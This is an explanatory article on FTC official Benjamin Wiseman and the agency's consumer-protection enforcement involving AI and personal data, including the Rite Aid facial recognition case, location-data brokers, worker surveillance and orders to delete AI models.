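# Benjamin Wiseman on FTC enforcement against harmful AI

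## Wiseman's career, the law the FTC applies, and the case for collecting less data

Benjamin Wiseman is a lawyer known for leading the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. The division enforces federal privacy and data security laws. Its lawyers also work on artificial intelligence (AI) and on biometrics, the technologies that recognize people by their face, voice or other bodily features. In talks and interviews during 2024, Wiseman argued that companies should collect less personal data and that existing law already applies to AI.

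Staff lawyers investigate cases and make recommendations, but the commissioners, not Wiseman, decide by vote. Three of the Commission's five seats were vacant in February 2026, according to *FTC Updates* (2026).

### Career

Wiseman studied at Brown University and Georgetown University Law Center, clerked for two federal courts and practiced at the law firm Covington & Burling, according to the D.C. Bar's *Benjamin M. Wiseman*. He then joined the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia. As lead privacy attorney in its consumer protection office, he investigated businesses that failed to protect personal information. He also worked on for-profit schools, student loan debt relief scams and the sharing economy, and later became the office's director. The biography lists no lawsuits against technology companies, so it is unclear what part, if any, he played in the District's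 cases against them.

He moved to the FTC in 2022 as a deputy director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, where he oversaw work on advertising and financial practices. He then went to the privacy division, which he leads as associate director, the bureau's title for a division head. His team there has more than 45 lawyers, according to *Benjamin Wiseman*, his speaker page at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

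The FTC's *Biographies* for a 2026 workshop give no date for that last move. Wiseman held the post by February 8, 2024, when he spoke at Harvard, and he kept it through the change of leadership in 2025. The organization chart in the FTC's *Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2025), updated that July, lists him as head of the division. The latest dated evidence is the agenda of the FTC's *Workshop on Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy*, where he moderated a panel on February 26, 2026. It does not show whether he still held the post in December 2026.

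### Section 5: deception, unfairness and the problem of money

Most of the division's best-known cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Its wording is old and general, and mentions neither privacy nor AI.

A company deceives consumers when it misleads reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. Broken privacy promises are the usual example. In 2026 the FTC settled with the dating app OkCupid, which it accused of sharing user data with an unrelated company without consent and of hiding this since 2014 (IAPP, *FTC Commissioner Meador stresses agency preference for 'case-by-case' enforcement*, 2026). At a September 2024 advertising industry summit, Wiseman advised companies, "Say what you do and do what you say." The deception standard is limited because a company that promises little, or that discloses everything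 in a policy nobody reads, may harm people without lying.

Unfairness can cover that gap, because it does not depend on a false statement. Congress wrote a test with three parts, which Bedoya (2024), in *Life in Hawtch-Hawtch*, a speech by an FTC commissioner of the time, set out in full:

- The practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers."
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
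- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC has to prove all three. A practice that does real harm is still lawful under this test if people could easily have avoided it, or if its benefits to consumers outweigh the harm.

Many investigations end in a consent order, a binding settlement in which a company accepts duties, usually without admitting wrongdoing. In a typical recent example, the commissioners voted 2-0 on June 5, 2026 to finalize an order against an education technology provider that, the FTC alleged, had protected student data poorly and lacked adequate deletion policies. The company agreed to run an information security program, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (June 16, 2026)* (2026). Such duties govern a company's future conduct but do not in themselves compensate anyone.

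Recovering money for victims became much harder in April 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The FTC had relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask federal courts both to stop a practice and to return money to its victims, but the Court held that the section allows injunctions and not monetary relief. The agency can still seek redress under Section 19, though more slowly. It can sue directly if a company has broken a specific FTC rule, but if the company has broken only Section 5, the FTC must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

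In a mid-2024 interview with The Record, *A top FTC official on the consumer privacy message*, Wiseman said AMG had taken away the Commission's most effective tool for returning money to consumers. The problem has continued under new leadership. In May 2026 the bureau's director, Christopher Mufarrige, again supported using a different statute, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which bans obtaining financial information under false pretenses, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC's "Future of Consumer Financial Protection" Workshop* (2026).

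### Why Wiseman thinks privacy policies fail

Because money is hard to recover, the terms of an order matter more. Wiseman gives his fullest account of what those terms should be in his interview with The Record. He criticizes notice and choice, the approach to privacy that relies on policies people are supposed to read and consent to.

Wiseman first argued that notice is "a fiction" if people have to sift through hundreds of thousands of pages of privacy policies to get it. Consent, in his account, means something only when people have both the information and a real alternative. He thought they often have neither, because daily life, including work, now takes place online and people can hardly stay away. This argument concerns the second part of Section 5's unfairness test. It holds that an injury is not reasonably avoidable merely because a document disclosed it.

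Wiseman said that commercial surveillance, the FTC's term for the business of collecting, analyzing and profiting from information about people, has for decades rewarded companies for gathering as much data as they can. He connected that habit to scams, to the exposure of people's visits to clinics and places of worship, and to a wider risk of data breaches. He saw AI companies continuing the trend of "overcollection," which was one of his reasons for welcoming a comprehensive federal privacy law. According to DAA's *FTC Remains Active on the Privacy Beat* (2024), the Digital Advertising Alliance's account of the September summit, he said that the internet grew up without such a law, that harmful data-sharing followed, and that it would be a mistake to let the same thing happen with AI.

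If reading disclosures and consenting to them do not protect people, and companies profit from collecting more data, another disclosure will not help much. Wiseman concluded that FTC orders should contain what he called substantive protections. These ban some practices outright and require data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. By his count, about 17 cases had included minimization provisions by then. His practical reason for them was that data a company never held cannot leak in a breach. In a smaller group of cases, the FTC had also made companies delete the products they had built from the data, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement.

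### Location data as the test case

Wiseman's main example was X-Mode, a data broker (a company that trades in personal information gathered elsewhere). The FTC alleged that X-Mode had unlawfully sold precise location data that included visits to medical and religious facilities, places where children go, and shelters for homeless people and survivors of domestic abuse. It called the practice unfair. The case fits his argument well because someone who carries a phone into a clinic has little chance of knowing that a broker is selling a record of the visit, and so has no practical way to prevent it.

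Wiseman told The Record that in the X-Mode case and a similar one against a data aggregator, "we banned the practice entirely." His description is somewhat broader than the X-Mode order, which prohibits the company from selling data about sensitive locations but allows it to deal in other location data under conditions.

Kochava, another broker, fought the FTC in court instead of settling, so a judge had to consider what counts as an injury. The FTC had challenged Kochava's sale of location data and of related products that sort people into audience segments. One difficulty is that any stalking or harassment would be done by a buyer who misuses the data, not by the broker. According to DAA's summary of the ruling, the court held that a defendant's own acts can cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury even if someone else inflicts the ultimate harm. The FTC supported this part of its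 case with real examples of people harmed by the disclosure of location and app data, though it did not allege that Kochava had caused those particular harms.

The court also found it plausible that the invasion of privacy was an injury in its own right. Wiseman, giving his own views at the summit, said without qualification that even with no secondary harm, "the loss of privacy itself is a substantial injury." If courts accept that, the FTC does not have to trace each data sale to a stalker or a thief. When he spoke, the case was still pending, and it was unsettled how far courts would accept the idea. "Plausible" is the standard for letting a lawsuit go forward, and a court applying it takes the FTC's allegations as true without testing them.

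### The objection from free services and differing preferences

The case against notice and choice met resistance within the Commission. In *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI* (Holyoak, 2024), a September speech to an advertising industry conference, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak agreed that regulators had relied too heavily on "the fiction of informed consent" and doubted she had ever read a privacy policy in full. But she defended targeted advertising, which pays for much of the free internet and helps small firms find customers. She cited research in which most people chose to accept tracking rather than pay for content.

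That finding is weaker than it sounds because, as Holyoak acknowledged in a footnote, the researchers did not offer people free content with untargeted ads. The evidence on how much targeting earns is also mixed. One study cited in the speech estimated that ads based on context alone are about a third as effective as ads that also use personal data, while another found a revenue difference of only 4%.

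Holyoak also doubted that the FTC had moved beyond notice and choice, arguing that the "bans" in its privacy orders are specific prohibitions with exceptions and consent requirements, not very different from earlier orders. This is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but it weakens the case for minimization less, because minimization is compatible with consent.

People also differ in how much they value privacy. AdExchanger's *FTC Consumer Protection Chief* (2025) reported Mufarrige's view that the same data can be highly private or not, depending on the context and the person. JD Supra's *FTC Signals Renewed Focus on Quantifying Privacy Harms and Benefits* reported a similar point from Daniel Wood, the FTC economist who moderated a panel with Wiseman at the February 2026 workshop. Wood said that a fairly small group with strong preferences accounts for a disproportionate share of the total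 value people place on privacy, and he wanted the agency to ask whether existing laws and tools already protect that group. A uniform ban may give most people protection they would not pay for, while a permissive default may seriously harm a minority.

These objections concern the last two parts of the unfairness test, avoidability and benefits. They are strongest for ordinary advertising and weakest for X-Mode's alleged conduct, because few people would knowingly trade a record of their clinic visits for a free app.

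### The rule that did not arrive

Individual orders bind only the companies that sign them, so in August 2022 the FTC published an advance notice, the preliminary stage of rulemaking, for a rule on commercial surveillance and data security. The notice drew about 11,000 comments, which Wiseman said in 2024 his staff were "closely reviewing." He would not discuss their contents, but he gave two general reasons why the agency was turning to rules: case-by-case enforcement might not be enough for marketwide problems, and a rule would restore a means of obtaining consumer redress that AMG had removed.

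Holyoak described the legal obstacle in her speech. Before proposing such a rule, the FTC must have reason to believe that the unfair or deceptive practices are prevalent. This means the agency must have grounds to think that a practice is unlawful as well as common.

The FTC had not proposed a rule when its leadership changed in January 2025. In 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador stressed the agency's preference for case-by-case enforcement, IAPP reported. That preference makes a marketwide rule unlikely under the present Commission.

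### Applying the argument to work

Employees are even less free than app users to refuse data collection, since they may lose their jobs for refusing. Wiseman discussed worker surveillance and AI in a lecture for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* on February 8, 2024. According to IAPP's short report, he said employers were using these technologies in ways that infringe workers' privacy and did not always safeguard the data they collected.

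Section 5 protects consumers, and an employee at work is not obviously a consumer. Wiseman answered that a consumer's right to protection "doesn't evaporate the minute they enter a factory or log into their computer," a passage Bedoya later quoted. He named three kinds of conduct that may bring liability: misleading workers about surveillance technology, failing to be open about the collection of their data, and deploying technology that harms them without corresponding benefits. The first is deception and the last is unfairness. Poor transparency could be either, depending on the facts.

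Wiseman drew on existing policy and cases. JD Supra's summary of the lecture mentions an FTC policy statement under which a company may break the law if it tracks gig workers' every move without explaining how this affects their pay or evaluations. A second statement warns against deceptive or careless use of biometrics. Wiseman also cited the X-Mode case and the Rite Aid facial recognition case, and said their principles apply equally to people under surveillance at work.

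The FTC has some precedent for protecting workers. In February 2021 it recovered $61.7 million in unpaid tips for Amazon Flex delivery drivers, and Bedoya noted that it did so regardless of their employment status. That case concerned withheld pay, however, and monitoring raises harder questions.

In his November 2024 speech, Bedoya credited Wiseman with making the unfairness argument earlier that year and worked through it part by part. To show substantial injury, Bedoya described a warehouse worker who damaged two discs while twisting and lunging every ten seconds through ten-hour shifts, with his pace tracked automatically. Washington State's safety regulator had issued citations in 2021 and 2022 asserting a "direct connection" between workers' injuries and the monitoring and discipline systems at two Amazon warehouses. In a 2017 survey of more than 2,000 call center workers, 58% reported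 a prescription for a stress- or anxiety-related illness, and those under more forms of monitoring reported more stress. That is a correlation, and hard jobs may simply attract more monitoring.

On avoidability, Bedoya questioned the claim that such technology gives workers more control, and suggested that it may instead leave them unable to escape the injury. On benefits, he asked whether the tools work at all. One program raised an alarm for emotional distress whenever a customer laughed. An employer would probably dispute the point about benefits most, because monitoring can also prevent accidents and catch security breaches, and faster work may lower prices for consumers.

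Both officials described practices that may be unlawful, and Bedoya said he was not accusing the companies he discussed of breaking the law. He also thought the FTC's unfairness authority would leave gaps, and called on lawmakers to fill them with worker privacy laws.

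## The Rite Aid facial recognition case

Wiseman's main example of how consumer law applies to AI was Rite Aid, a Philadelphia drugstore chain. From 2012 to 2020, the company used facial recognition in some stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The FTC (2023) alleged in a federal court complaint on December 19, 2023, that the system had wrongly flagged customers thousands of times and that Rite Aid had done little to prevent it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*, called the case the agency's first Section 5 action over alleged algorithmic bias. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so most of the public detail about the system comes from the FTC.

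### From a photo to a confrontation

Rite Aid got the technology from two vendors, one after the other. Staff built a watchlist of "persons of interest" by enrolling photos, many taken from security cameras or on phones. Some employees photographed people's driver's licenses. Where they could, staff added the person's name, year of birth and a note of what the person had allegedly done. Rite Aid trained store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible," and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept the images indefinitely.

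Cameras tried to capture the face of everyone who entered or moved through a store, and software compared each face with the watchlist. The software gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their company phones. The alert usually showed both photos and an instruction but left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold.

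Most enrollments carried the instruction "Approach and Identify," which meant that employees should approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Other instructions were to observe the person and provide customer service, to escort a patient to the pharmacy, or to call 911. Staff often went further than instructed. Between December 2019 and July 2020, when the instruction was to observe or provide service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing them. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the technology, and it told employees not to reveal it to customers or the media.

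### The alleged failures

The FTC did not claim that facial recognition is unlawful in itself. It alleged that Rite Aid had skipped reasonable precautions.

Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy, although the vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in their contract. Rite Aid did not measure false positives (alerts that wrongly identify a person as someone on the watchlist) during its initial pilot. When it changed vendors, it again sought no test results. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance."

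Rite Aid had rules for photos, including even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses, but staff regularly broke them. One employee told a vendor that most of the enrolled images taken by the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst. An executive complained that one bad photo enrolled earlier the same day had already set off "dozens of false alerts." That photo carried an instruction to contact the police.

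Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but the company almost never checked that employees had received it. The materials mostly explained how to use the website and app, and nobody taught staff how to compare two faces. Employees were supposed to confirm a match by calling out the person's name, but by July 2020 most enrollments had no name.

The first vendor's system could not record whether an alert was correct. The second vendor's system could, and Rite Aid required staff to log the outcome of every alert, but they did not do this for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. Rite Aid therefore could not work out how often its system was wrong. The FTC had to rely on partial records and indirect signs, mainly distance and timing.

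### What the numbers imply

In those same months, over 5,000 alerts came from stores more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the photo. A shoplifter can travel, so distance alone does not prove a mistake. But in one five-day period, a single photo produced over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores, with hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles, and no shopper could have made all those visits.

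In the FTC's most detailed example, employees in the Bronx enrolled a photo on May 16, 2020. Between then and July, it set off over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of all alerts in the period. The whole system must therefore have produced more than 20,000 alerts in at most eleven weeks, or roughly 260 a day. Popular Science's *Rite Aid can’t use facial recognition technology for the next five years* put the number of stores with the technology at around 200, which works out to more than one alert per store per day.

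Over 99% of the alerts for the Bronx photo came from stores in or near Los Angeles, leaving about ten for the rest of the country, including the Bronx. At least four times, stores in New York and California both reported the person within 24 hours of each other. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, or about 30, and marked all of those a "Bad Match."

If nearly all of this photo's alerts were wrong, then close to one in twenty of all alerts were false positives, even if every other alert was correct. That figure is a minimum, and photos enrolled near Seattle and in Norfolk, Virginia, also set off hundreds of alerts, mostly in distant cities. The true error rate remains unknown because the alerts that staff logged may not be typical.

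A long watchlist makes errors of this kind hard to avoid. If the software wrongly matched only one pair of faces in a million, a shopper compared with 20,000 photos would still have about a 2% chance of setting off a false alert, and the great majority of shoppers are not on any watchlist.

### Which shoppers faced the most risk

About 80% of Rite Aid stores were in plurality-White areas, where White people were the largest group. But about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in plurality non-White areas. On those figures, a store in a plurality non-White area was about six times as likely to have the technology as one in a plurality-White area. Rite Aid had prioritized what it called "urban" areas and stores along public transportation routes, and the FTC alleged that it never considered whom this would affect.

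These figures measure exposure, not whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The FTC relied on confidence scores to address that question. Alerts in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores than alerts in plurality-White areas. Alerts for enrollments with typically feminine names were also significantly more likely to have low scores. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. This evidence is suggestive but indirect because it describes neighborhoods and names on the watchlist, not the shoppers the system flagged.

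### Applying the unfairness test

The FTC brought the facial recognition charge under the three-part unfairness test. In that charge, it treated racial disparity as part of the harm rather than as a separate violation.

To show substantial injury, the FTC described what employees did after false alerts. They followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or employers, and called the police. They also made people leave without buying medicine. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distraught. Missed medicine and lost working time are concrete losses that are easier to measure than humiliation. The FTC did not say how many people suffered each kind of harm.

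The second part, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, is the easiest to show. Shoppers did not know about the system and could not have known whether they resembled a blurry photo from another city. A sign at the door would have helped only people with another convenient pharmacy, which fits Wiseman's view that consent requires a real alternative.

The FTC said least about benefits, asserting in one sentence that they did not outweigh the harms. It was challenging Rite Aid's use of the system without reasonable safeguards, and the benefits of omitting them look small, because skipping tests and training does not help a store catch more thieves. Rite Aid could have argued that less theft means lower prices and fewer store closures, but those benefits would have counted for more if the FTC had challenged all use of facial recognition in shops.

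### The order

The commissioners voted 3-0 to file the complaint and the proposed settlement. The FTC's announcement named five principal staff attorneys, and Wiseman was not among them. Judge Kelley Hodge entered the settlement on February 26, 2024. On March 5 the Commission wrote the new terms into a 2010 order against Rite Aid, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The 2010 order concerned data security, and the complaint also accused Rite Aid of violating it by failing to vet vendors that handled personal information.

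The FTC's *Decision and Order* contains these immediate duties on facial recognition:

- For five years, Rite Aid may not use the technology for security or surveillance in its stores or online.
- Within 45 days, it must delete the photos and videos from the old system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and swear that it has done so.
- Within 60 days, it must instruct third parties that received this material, other than government bodies, to delete it too, and demand written confirmation.

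Further conditions apply to any other biometric system, and to facial recognition once the ban ends. Rite Aid must test the system under realistic conditions before using it and at least once a year afterward. It must also measure whether errors vary by race, sex, age or disability. Staff must record whether each result was accurate. At least monthly, the company must review its watchlist and remove any photo linked to two or more wrong results. Under those rules, the Bronx photo should have come off the list within about a month.

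Rite Aid must also notify people in writing when it enrolls them or acts against them, unless safety concerns prevent this, and must investigate their complaints. It may not use a system without sound scientific evidence that the system is likely to be accurate. In a statement quoted by The Record, Commissioner Bedoya called the order "a baseline" for a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program.

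None of the order's 18 provisions compensates the people the system misidentified. Since the *AMG* ruling, the FTC has had no quick way to win them money in a case like this.

### Wiseman's lesson: old rules, new tool

According to DAA, Wiseman told the September 2024 advertising summit about the FTC's allegation that Rite Aid employees had called the police on a Black woman because of an AI match, although the matched photo showed a white woman with blonde hair. According to the complaint, staff also asked the woman to leave before they realized the mistake. Rite Aid employees themselves described the photo as showing "a white lady with blonde hair."

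Human review is an obvious safeguard against software errors, but it failed in this example. Alerts generally showed both photos, so the people who acted on this one could apparently have seen that the photos didn't match.

Wiseman said, "AI is a new tool but the (old) rules still apply." The argument is persuasive in the Rite Aid case. A store that threw customers out on the word of an unreliable informant, without checking or keeping records, would raise the same questions about whether customers were injured, whether they could have avoided the injury, and whether the benefits outweighed it. The FTC could bring its case without an AI statute or an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

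One objection is that companies need to know in advance what an old, general law requires of a new technology. The FTC issued its warning about biometrics in 2023, about three years after Rite Aid had switched its system off. At the summit, Wiseman cited the material the agency had published on AI and machine learning since 2012. Such guidance does not bind companies the way a rule does, but the objection is weaker for Rite Aid because it had broken its own standards for photos.

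Delay is a more serious limit. Rite Aid used the technology for at least seven years, and the FTC sued more than three years after it stopped. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), thought the action would push companies to examine AI systems before adopting them. But he said the FTC can "only take it case by case" and that legislation was needed, according to EPIC's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023).

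### Rite Aid's reply and the missing trial

Rite Aid said it respected the FTC's inquiry but "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. It said it had run a pilot program in a limited number of stores and ended it more than three years earlier, before the investigation began.

The dates are consistent with the FTC's account, but "pilot" understates a program that covered around 200 stores and lasted at least seven years. The FTC described a small pilot followed by a wider rollout, and alleged that Rite Aid stopped only after learning that press coverage was about to appear.

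Ending its use of facial recognition early could still have helped Rite Aid in court, because the FTC can seek an injunction only if it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to. The agency argued that Rite Aid still ran pharmacies and had the means and incentive to start again. The two sides settled, so no judge decided whether that was enough or whether the FTC could prove all three parts of the unfairness test, and another retailer could contest any of these points.

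### Why civil liberties groups wanted more

Privacy groups welcomed the settlement but thought a five-year ban on one company was too little. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that Rite Aid's conduct would have been wrong even with perfectly accurate software, because a store that scans everyone "assumes the guilt of everyone who walks in the door." This goes beyond the FTC's theory, which depends on false positives and under which a well-tested system with trained staff might be lawful. The order lets Rite Aid use facial recognition again after five years if it meets the conditions.

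EFF called for laws requiring businesses to get opt-in consent before collecting anyone's biometrics. Shoplifters would refuse consent, so such a law would end watchlists of this kind almost as surely as a ban. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York civil rights group, asked for a ban. Its director said that individual enforcement actions were crucial but "no substitute for a complete ban on this technology" (S.T.O.P., 2023). Fight for the Future's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition* (2023) called for an end to both corporate and government use of the technology.

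The Rite Aid evidence only partly supports these demands. It shows how badly people can be treated when facial recognition is used carelessly, but it reveals little about careful use, so the case for a total ban has to rest on objections to the surveillance itself. The groups were right, though, that one settlement would not affect most shops. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (July 2026) described facial recognition as "virtually unregulated" in Washington State.

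### What became of the company and the order

Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled. It emerged from bankruptcy as a private company in September 2024 and filed again in May 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That October it closed its last 89 stores (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

The order appears to still be in force. In January 2026 the FTC's page on the case still described Rite Aid as prohibited from using facial recognition. The ban runs until March 2029 and the order as a whole until at least 2044. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, in December 2025 as part of a wider review of past orders. There is no sign that it has done the same for Rite Aid.

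Rite Aid no longer has any stores, so the order's ban on facial recognition in stores has little effect on it. The order also binds Rite Aid's "successors and assigns," but it is unclear whether that includes CVS, a rival chain that acquired stores and records from Rite Aid but not the whole company. CVS took over prescription files from 626 pharmacies. It also runs 63 former Rite Aid and Bartell Drugs stores in Idaho, Oregon and Washington, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in October 2025.

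## Training data and orders to delete AI models

The FTC ordered Rite Aid to delete any models derived from shoppers' photos, although its complaint was about how the company used facial recognition. More often, the FTC has ordered companies to delete models because of how they got the data. The easiest source of training data is often a company's existing customers, who may have handed over their information under terms that didn't mention AI.

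### The warning about changed terms

In February 2024 the FTC addressed this temptation in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). The agency described a conflict of interest between companies' promises to protect their users' data and their strong business reasons to feed it into AI products. It said it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using customers' data for AI training and disclose this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms of service or privacy policy, in passages reproduced in The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025).

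The FTC would still have to prove deception or unfairness in each case. It could charge deception because the company broke its original promise, even if its new policy is accurate. It could charge unfairness partly because people cannot avoid a use of their data that the company adopts after they have handed it over.

The theory was about twenty years old. According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the FTC had used it against Gateway Learning, the company behind the reading program Hooked on Phonics, for changing its privacy policy without notice or consent so it could share customers' data. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the warning late, noting that Google had updated its policy in July 2023.

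Wiseman defended the post in his interview with The Record. He said companies were changing their terms so they could use data for machine learning or sell it for that purpose, which he called "a concerning trend." He also said the FTC publishes such messages to signal which practices worry it. When asked for past cases, he cited Vitagene.

### What the Vitagene case covers

Vitagene, later renamed 1Health.io, sold DNA test kits and used the results to write reports on customers' health and ancestry. It had said it would share this information only in limited circumstances, such as with a customer's doctor. In June 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had rewritten its policy in 2020 to allow sharing with more kinds of businesses, including supermarket chains and supplement makers. Vitagene applied the new terms to data it already held, without notifying customers or getting their consent.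 The FTC also accused it of leaving nearly 2,400 health reports in publicly accessible online storage.

Samuel Levine, then director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, said the FTC Act prohibits "unilaterally applying material privacy policy changes to previously collected data." The FTC announced that the final order required the company to pay $75,000 and get express consent before sharing health data, whether customers had supplied it before or after the 2020 change.

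The Vitagene case supports the AI warning only by analogy. It concerned sharing data with other businesses, and the terms the FTC announced do not include deleting a model. The deception argument applies easily to AI training, because a company breaks its promise whether it sells the data or trains on it. The unfairness argument is harder to apply, because the injury from training an internal model may be difficult to identify, whereas a customer whose genetic data reaches a supermarket has an obvious complaint. Vitagene settled, so no judge ruled on either theory.

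### Announced changes and data collected for AI

Vitagene allegedly made a retroactive change without notice or consent, which is easier to challenge than a publicly announced one. The Record's interviewer asked Wiseman about companies that openly say they will use people's posts for AI, even though this isn't the business their customers thought they had signed up for. He did not answer directly and returned to the guidance and the cases on retroactive changes.

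Other officials' statements seem to differ on whether companies can change their terms just by notifying customers. Levine's wording seems to cover announced changes, because a company that announces new terms without asking its customers is still acting unilaterally. But FTC Chair Lina Khan said in early 2024 that firms must "actively notify users" instead of quietly rewriting their terms, according to The Record's *FTC's Khan warns tech industry*. That suggests clear notice might be enough. Wiseman's criticism of notice and choice supports the stricter reading, but he did not draw that conclusion in the interview.

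A company that collects data for AI from the start and says so breaks no earlier promise. The FTC would have to show that the practice is unfair or violates a more specific law, such as the one protecting children's data. Khan said in the same speech that sensitive health, location and browsing data is "simply off limits for model training." She was describing the remedies the agency was developing in its cases, not a general rule. The FTC might struggle to prove substantial injury when the material is less sensitive, such as public posts.

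### From Cambridge Analytica to Alexa

Once a company has trained a model, it can delete the underlying data and still keep much of what it wanted from the data. Algorithmic disgorgement prevents this by requiring the company to delete the model too.

The FTC first ordered a company to delete an algorithm in November 2019, in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 250,000 to 270,000 Facebook users had answered a personality survey and let an app collect their profile data. The app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, used their answers and their "likes" to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score their Facebook friends, who had never taken the survey. The app collected data on 50 to 65 million of them. Once the algorithm was trained, most of the value lay in the algorithm and the scores rather than in the survey answers.

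The violation was deception, because the app told users it would not download their names or other identifiable information but collected their Facebook user IDs. According to Phillips in *Opinion of the Commission*, Cambridge Analytica and its partners had added that assurance after half of the participants refused access. The Commission ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it "in whole or in part."

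Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, came next. According to the FTC's January 2021 announcement, the company said it would not apply facial recognition to people's photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users, it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets, and used the results to develop technology that it sold to business customers. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete:

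- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- face embeddings, the numerical descriptions of facial features, for users who had not expressly consented;
- any facial recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos.

Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the company had to give up "the fruits of its deception." He called this a course correction because the Commission had previously let violators keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*.

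In 2022 the FTC extended the remedy to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before a service collects personal information from children under 13. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight that recorded their food intake, activity and weight. The FTC alleged that the companies collected this information without proper parental notice and consent and kept it indefinitely. The companies had to destroy any algorithms derived from the unlawfully collected data, and the data itself unless parents later consented. They also paid a $1.5 million penalty. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identified this as the first use of the remedy under COPPA.

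The 2023 case over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant differs from this history because the announced settlement terms do not require Amazon to delete the existing Alexa model. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked, and used unlawfully retained data to improve Alexa. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data, and stop using data covered by deletion requests to create or improve products. These terms restrict future training, but Amazon could apparently keep whatever the model had already learned from the recordings.

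### Wiseman's count and the case for deterrence

Wiseman estimated in mid-2024 that the FTC had used the remedy in "about eight cases." Margot Kaminski, a law professor, named seven in a 2025 review for Jotwell, *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls*: Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, WW, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast. Wiseman spoke of deleting "data products," so his count may include more than AI models.

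Wiseman said the remedy covers models because taking away only the data would leave in place the reward for gathering it. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter had made the same argument, saying that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" built on it (Mintz, 2024). When the interviewer asked whether the remedy deters companies, Wiseman explained why it should but offered no evidence that it had.

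He also discussed the subject at the 2024 SXSW festival, where he was one of four people listed for a panel called *Ripping Out the Machine*. The organizers' program described model deletion as "a powerful tool" but included the question of whether it could really make companies change. According to the program, the FTC had most recently used the remedy against Amazon. The FTC announced settlements over Alexa and Ring, Amazon's home security subsidiary, on the same day, but the description fits Ring better because only Ring is on Kaminski's list. SXSW says participants write these program texts, so the wording is not necessarily Wiseman's.

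Kaminski suggests that the FTC may have been building a replacement for the monetary remedies it lost in the *AMG* ruling of April 2021. This could help explain why the agency used model deletion more often afterward, but not why it started, because the Cambridge Analytica order and the proposed Everalbum settlement both came before the ruling.

### A hypothetical: 1% of the training data

Suppose a company trains a model on ten million records, of which it collected 100,000, or 1%, unlawfully. The model is worth $100 million, and each record contributes equally to that value, so the unlawful ones add $1 million. A full training run costs $10 million, and an attempt to remove the unlawful records' influence from the finished model costs $100,000. These figures are invented.

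| Remedy | Company's loss if caught | Chance of being caught above which cheating stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model and never replace it | $100 million | 1% |
| Retrain without the unlawful records | About $11 million | About 9% |
| Approximate unlearning | About $1.1 million | About 91% |

The last column divides the $1 million gain by the loss. Deletion deters best because it puts the whole model at risk for a small advantage, but it looks excessive for the same reason. Approximate unlearning takes away little more than the company gained, so a company that expects to escape detection even one time in five would still expect to profit from breaking the law. Adding a fine would change that, but the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

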